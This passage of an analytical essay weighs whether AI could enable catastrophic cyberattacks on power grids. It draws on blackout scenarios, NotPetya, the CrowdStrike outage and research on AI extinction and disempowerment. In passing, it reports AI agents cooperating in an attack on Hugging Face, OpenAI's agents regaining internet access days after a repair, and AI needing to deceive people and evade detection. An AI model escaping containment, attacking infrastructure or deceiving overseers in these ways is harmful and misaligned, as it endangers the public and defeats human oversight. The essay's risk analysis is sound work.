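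Van der Merwe considered causing such a blackout by physically damaging critical equipment or by triggering a cascade and then sustaining it. A cascade can start because a grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. When a large line or generator drops out, others carry more load, and protective relays disconnect any that exceed their limits. In August 2003 a disturbance in Ohio spread this way and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Nobody had attacked the grid, but alarm software at the Ohio utility had failed. Most of the equipment survived, so operators only had to restart it, and most customers had power again within about two days. Official investigators cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the American losses. An attacker who wanted a week-long blackout would have to break equipment or keep disrupting the grid while crews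 tried to restart it.

Van der Merwe found that no single technical step blocks the attackers. He thought the main constraint was operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. AI agents might supply some of the missing skills and organisation without having bodies. Axios' *The Big One* (2026), based on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, similarly claims that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by multiplying and speeding up the attacks that adversaries can already carry out. About 700 agents did cooperate against Hugging Face, but they attacked one company's fairly uniform computers. Grid companies use many kinds of equipment, and no agent has shown that it can run a campaign against a hundred such companies.

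He thought the likelihood depended on the attacker. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk. AI that let less skilled attackers do it would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. He therefore concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive precautions designed around it. He thought attacks causing $10 billion in damage looked easier and might provide a more useful warning threshold.

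The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent if the victim cannot identify the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt adversaries to attack if they expect to stay hidden. The threat also does little to deter an AI that acts without a government behind it.

### An insurance market's blackout

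Eleven years earlier, Lloyd's, a London insurance market, and the University of Cambridge had described a similar attack in *Business Blackout* (2015). In their fictional scenario, hired hackers spend months getting malicious software into the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States. They reach more than 100 sites, but protective relays block them at 57 per cent of the control rooms. On a hot July day they damage 50 generators, using the effect that the Aurora test demonstrated. The damage sets off a cascade that leaves 93 million people without power.

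About half of the affected area has power again within three days, while parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Much of the delay occurs because companies with undamaged generators refuse to reconnect them until someone can explain what destroyed the others, and engineers do not know which sites the software has infected. AI could help defenders most by shortening this investigation, so that working generators can be reconnected sooner.

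The Cambridge researchers modelled three versions of the blackout. For each, they calculated how long a power cut across the whole region would have to last to lose the same amount of supply, which gives an average outage per person.

| Scenario | Average days without power | Direct loss of business revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, standard version | 3.8 | $61 billion |
| Lloyd's, slower repairs | 8.1 | $130 billion |
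| Lloyd's, 100 generators damaged | 13.8 | $223 billion |
| GovAI, 100 million people | about 7 | about $100 billion of total damage |

In all three Lloyd's versions, the direct loss is about $173 per person per day in 2015 dollars. The total direct loss therefore depends almost entirely on how long people wait for power, and repair crews working twice as fast would halve it. Lloyd's also estimated that the whole economy would lose between $243 billion and just over $1 trillion in output over five years. These larger totals include effects on supply chains, trade and confidence, and depend more heavily on the economic model.

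Lloyd's presented the scenario as a stress test, called it improbable and did not calculate its probability. Lloyd's had a commercial interest in getting companies to think about risks that their insurance did not cover. In *Quantifying Improbability*, a study from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018) tried to estimate the odds. They listed the region's real power plants, treated each break-in as a matter of chance, and simulated many attacks to see how often the hackers could remove about 18,000 megawatts, a tenth of the region's capacity. They found that the attack as Lloyd's described it was possible but improbable. It became considerably more probable if the hackers were slightly more skilled or willing to take more risk, or if the researchers dropped arbitrary limits on what the hackers could do. The simulations favoured the hackers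 by ignoring their chance of being caught during the preparations.

Small changes in defence had large effects too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers try 100 plants and need to succeed at 50. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance, they reach their goal about 54 per cent of the time. If better security lowers that chance to 40 per cent, they reach their goal about 3 per cent of the time, and if the chance is 60 per cent, they reach it about 98 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that a defence could be far from perfect and still almost rule out a successful attack.

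This result is less reassuring if the plants share a flaw, because attacks on them then tend to succeed or fail together. In the example, if a single flaw decided the outcome at all 100 plants, lowering the chance of exploiting it from 50 to 40 per cent would lower the hackers' chance of success only to 40 per cent. Shared equipment made the French attack possible, and copies of one AI model would probably also make the same mistakes and discoveries.

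In a 2017 memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, Robert Knake wrote that utilities' security was unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. Yet in December 2025, Ball (2025) testified to Congress for E-ISAC that nobody had yet attributed any loss of load (an interruption of customers' supply) to a cyberattack, evidently referring to North America. Van der Merwe's point about retaliation would explain how both could be right.

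### Ports and airports stopped by office software

Attackers can stop physical services without tampering with an industrial controller. In 2017 Sandworm's program NotPetya disabled office computers in many countries. It halted Maersk, a Danish company that handled about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*. The ships could still sail, but many terminals had lost their records of which container to give to which lorry.

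Maersk's chairman said that staff had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported in *Wired* that the program had wiped all but one copy of a directory that the company's network needed. The surviving copy was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the program could reach it. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who carried it to Britain.

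The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion, so an attack of the size that van der Merwe considered easier has already happened once, although it hit office computers around the world and not a power grid. John Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya may be the most expensive cyberattack in history, and that damage from cyberattacks has not been very large "in the grand scheme of things". This record is a good reason to doubt that a $100 billion attack is imminent, but it is less informative about attackers with new tools. Halstead and Luca Righetti have since modelled how AI might help people to write programs like NotPetya, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026).

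On 19 July 2024 an accident caused losses of a similar size. The American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

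CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Somebody had to restart each of these in a special mode and delete a file. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers this way would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. Many people worked on the repairs at the same time, and CrowdStrike said that 97 per cent of its Windows software was running again by 25 July. The update did its damage in minutes, and the need for manual work slowed only the repair. A hostile program would have been worse, because the CrowdStrike update left the data intact.

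Such events are still uncommon, judging by Waterfall's count of 57 attacks with physical effects in 2025, and Waterfall, as a vendor, has little reason to undercount. But many small attacks can add up to large losses. One panellist in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year, the survey's threshold for a catastrophic economic impact. This is one expert's opinion about a yearly total, so it doesn't contradict Halstead's claim about single attacks.

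### The dispute over household appliances

An attacker might also disturb a grid without breaking into an electricity company, by hijacking customers' appliances. If many internet-connected heaters or air conditioners switch on together, the jump in demand slows the generators slightly and changes how power flows through the network, which can overload some lines. *BlackIoT* (2018), a Princeton University paper by Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor, simulated a 1 per cent rise in demand on the Polish grid at its summer peak of 2008. The resulting cascade of failures cut off 86 per cent of demand. They calculated that an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners, equivalent to one in each of 1.5 per cent of Polish households.

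Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick disagreed in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, including its protective equipment and the rules that equipment follows during a cascade. One rule automatically disconnects blocks of customers when generators slow too much, which reduces demand to what the remaining generators can supply. In their simulations, an attack could split the grid into separate parts or trigger these disconnections, but the protections prevented a complete blackout across a wide range of attacks.

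The 2019 study is the better guide to a well-run grid because it models the equipment designed to stop a cascade. Its results may not hold for every grid, since operators have to maintain that equipment and set it correctly. The equipment might also fail if an attacker disabled relays, as the makers of the 2016 Kyiv program apparently tried to do. Many customers would lose power even if the equipment worked.

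Hendrycks and his co-authors went further in 2025, writing that hijacked thermostats could create surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Neither simulation supports that claim, because both mainly modeled generators slowing down and lines dropping out. A burnt-out transformer is also a different kind of loss from a blackout, because operators can't restart it.

### Do cyberattacks achieve anything lasting?

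Some scholars of war doubt that cyberattacks matter as much as these scenarios suggest. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which all long predate computers. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the damage is usually temporary. A blackout gives an enemy a few hours or days, and unless soldiers use that time to seize something, the victim repairs the grid and the balance of power returns to what it was.

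Events since then have mostly supported that view. Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges, Ukrainian crews restored power by closing their breakers, and missiles were a greater danger than the 2022 blackout to the people who lived through it.

Both men were asking what a state can gain, but a blackout can kill people even if the attacker gains nothing. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where power returned in little more than a day. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of people and days, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would kill several thousand. This estimate is crude, and later days would probably be more dangerous as water, medicine and fuel ran short. Those deaths and $100 billion in damage would make the attack comparable to Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than a thousand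 people and caused about $125 billion in damage.

Gartzke's claim that the damage is temporary also depends on defenders repairing systems faster than attackers can disrupt them again. Human attackers usually lose their access once defenders understand how they got in. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within days of a repair, which suggests that persistent software could slow recovery. However, crews can run much of a grid by hand. Lasting damage would require an attack to hit more targets than crews can reach or destroy equipment that takes months or years to replace. No cyberattack has yet done either to a national grid.

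### When nobody can repair the damage

One panellist in the survey thought AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost more than $20 billion a year. Another comment in the same survey compared them to earthquakes, in that people probably cannot fully stop them but can recover if they prepare and become good at rebuilding.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters with strong records gave 70 per cent, and members of the public gave 35 per cent. A single large industrial accident could kill 50 people, so these forecasts provide little evidence about the chance of a $100 billion blackout.

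Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds of permanent catastrophe: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over their future. Evidence that an AI could cause a serious failure does not establish that it could cause any of these, which is a much stronger claim. People live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not by itself kill everyone.

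In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate warming of the climate. They could not describe a case in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, though they did not rule one out. They concluded that to pose such a threat, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant cyber-physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it while avoiding detection, and keep operating without human maintainers.

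Digital attacks provide some evidence about control of machinery, since intruders have opened breakers and AI models have moved a robotic arm in a laboratory. But controlling refrigerators or substations is far from controlling anything that could kill everyone. The evidence is weakest that an AI could survive without people to maintain its hardware. If the grid fails, a data centre can run on diesel generators until the fuel runs out, usually within days unless somebody delivers more. Its disks, fans and processors also wear out, and replacing them requires factories, ships and technicians. Smith's doubts about robots are therefore a strong objection to the idea that an AI could survive without people, though they are a weak answer to cyberattacks.

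An AI's need for electricity is only a limited safeguard against blackouts. An AI that blacked out the grid might switch itself off, but one with a copy in Texas or Finland could black out New York and keep running. The American mainland has three large grids that run separately, and a disturbance in one spreads across that grid but not readily to the others. The need for electricity matters more as the attack grows, and would be decisive only for an AI that tried to disable power everywhere. It would not deter a person who used the AI as a tool and did not mind losing it. It also would not stop an AI that disregarded its own survival, and some of the agents at Hugging Face ruined their own runs to get information for the others.

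An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would need people to repair its hardware until robots could replace them, so the physical-bottleneck argument still largely holds for extinction. It applies much less to disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki note that disempowerment could happen without an initial disaster, if people gradually handed over decisions until they had no realistic way to take them back. Rulers have always held power while depending on others for food and housing, and an AI that paid people to maintain it would be in much the same position.
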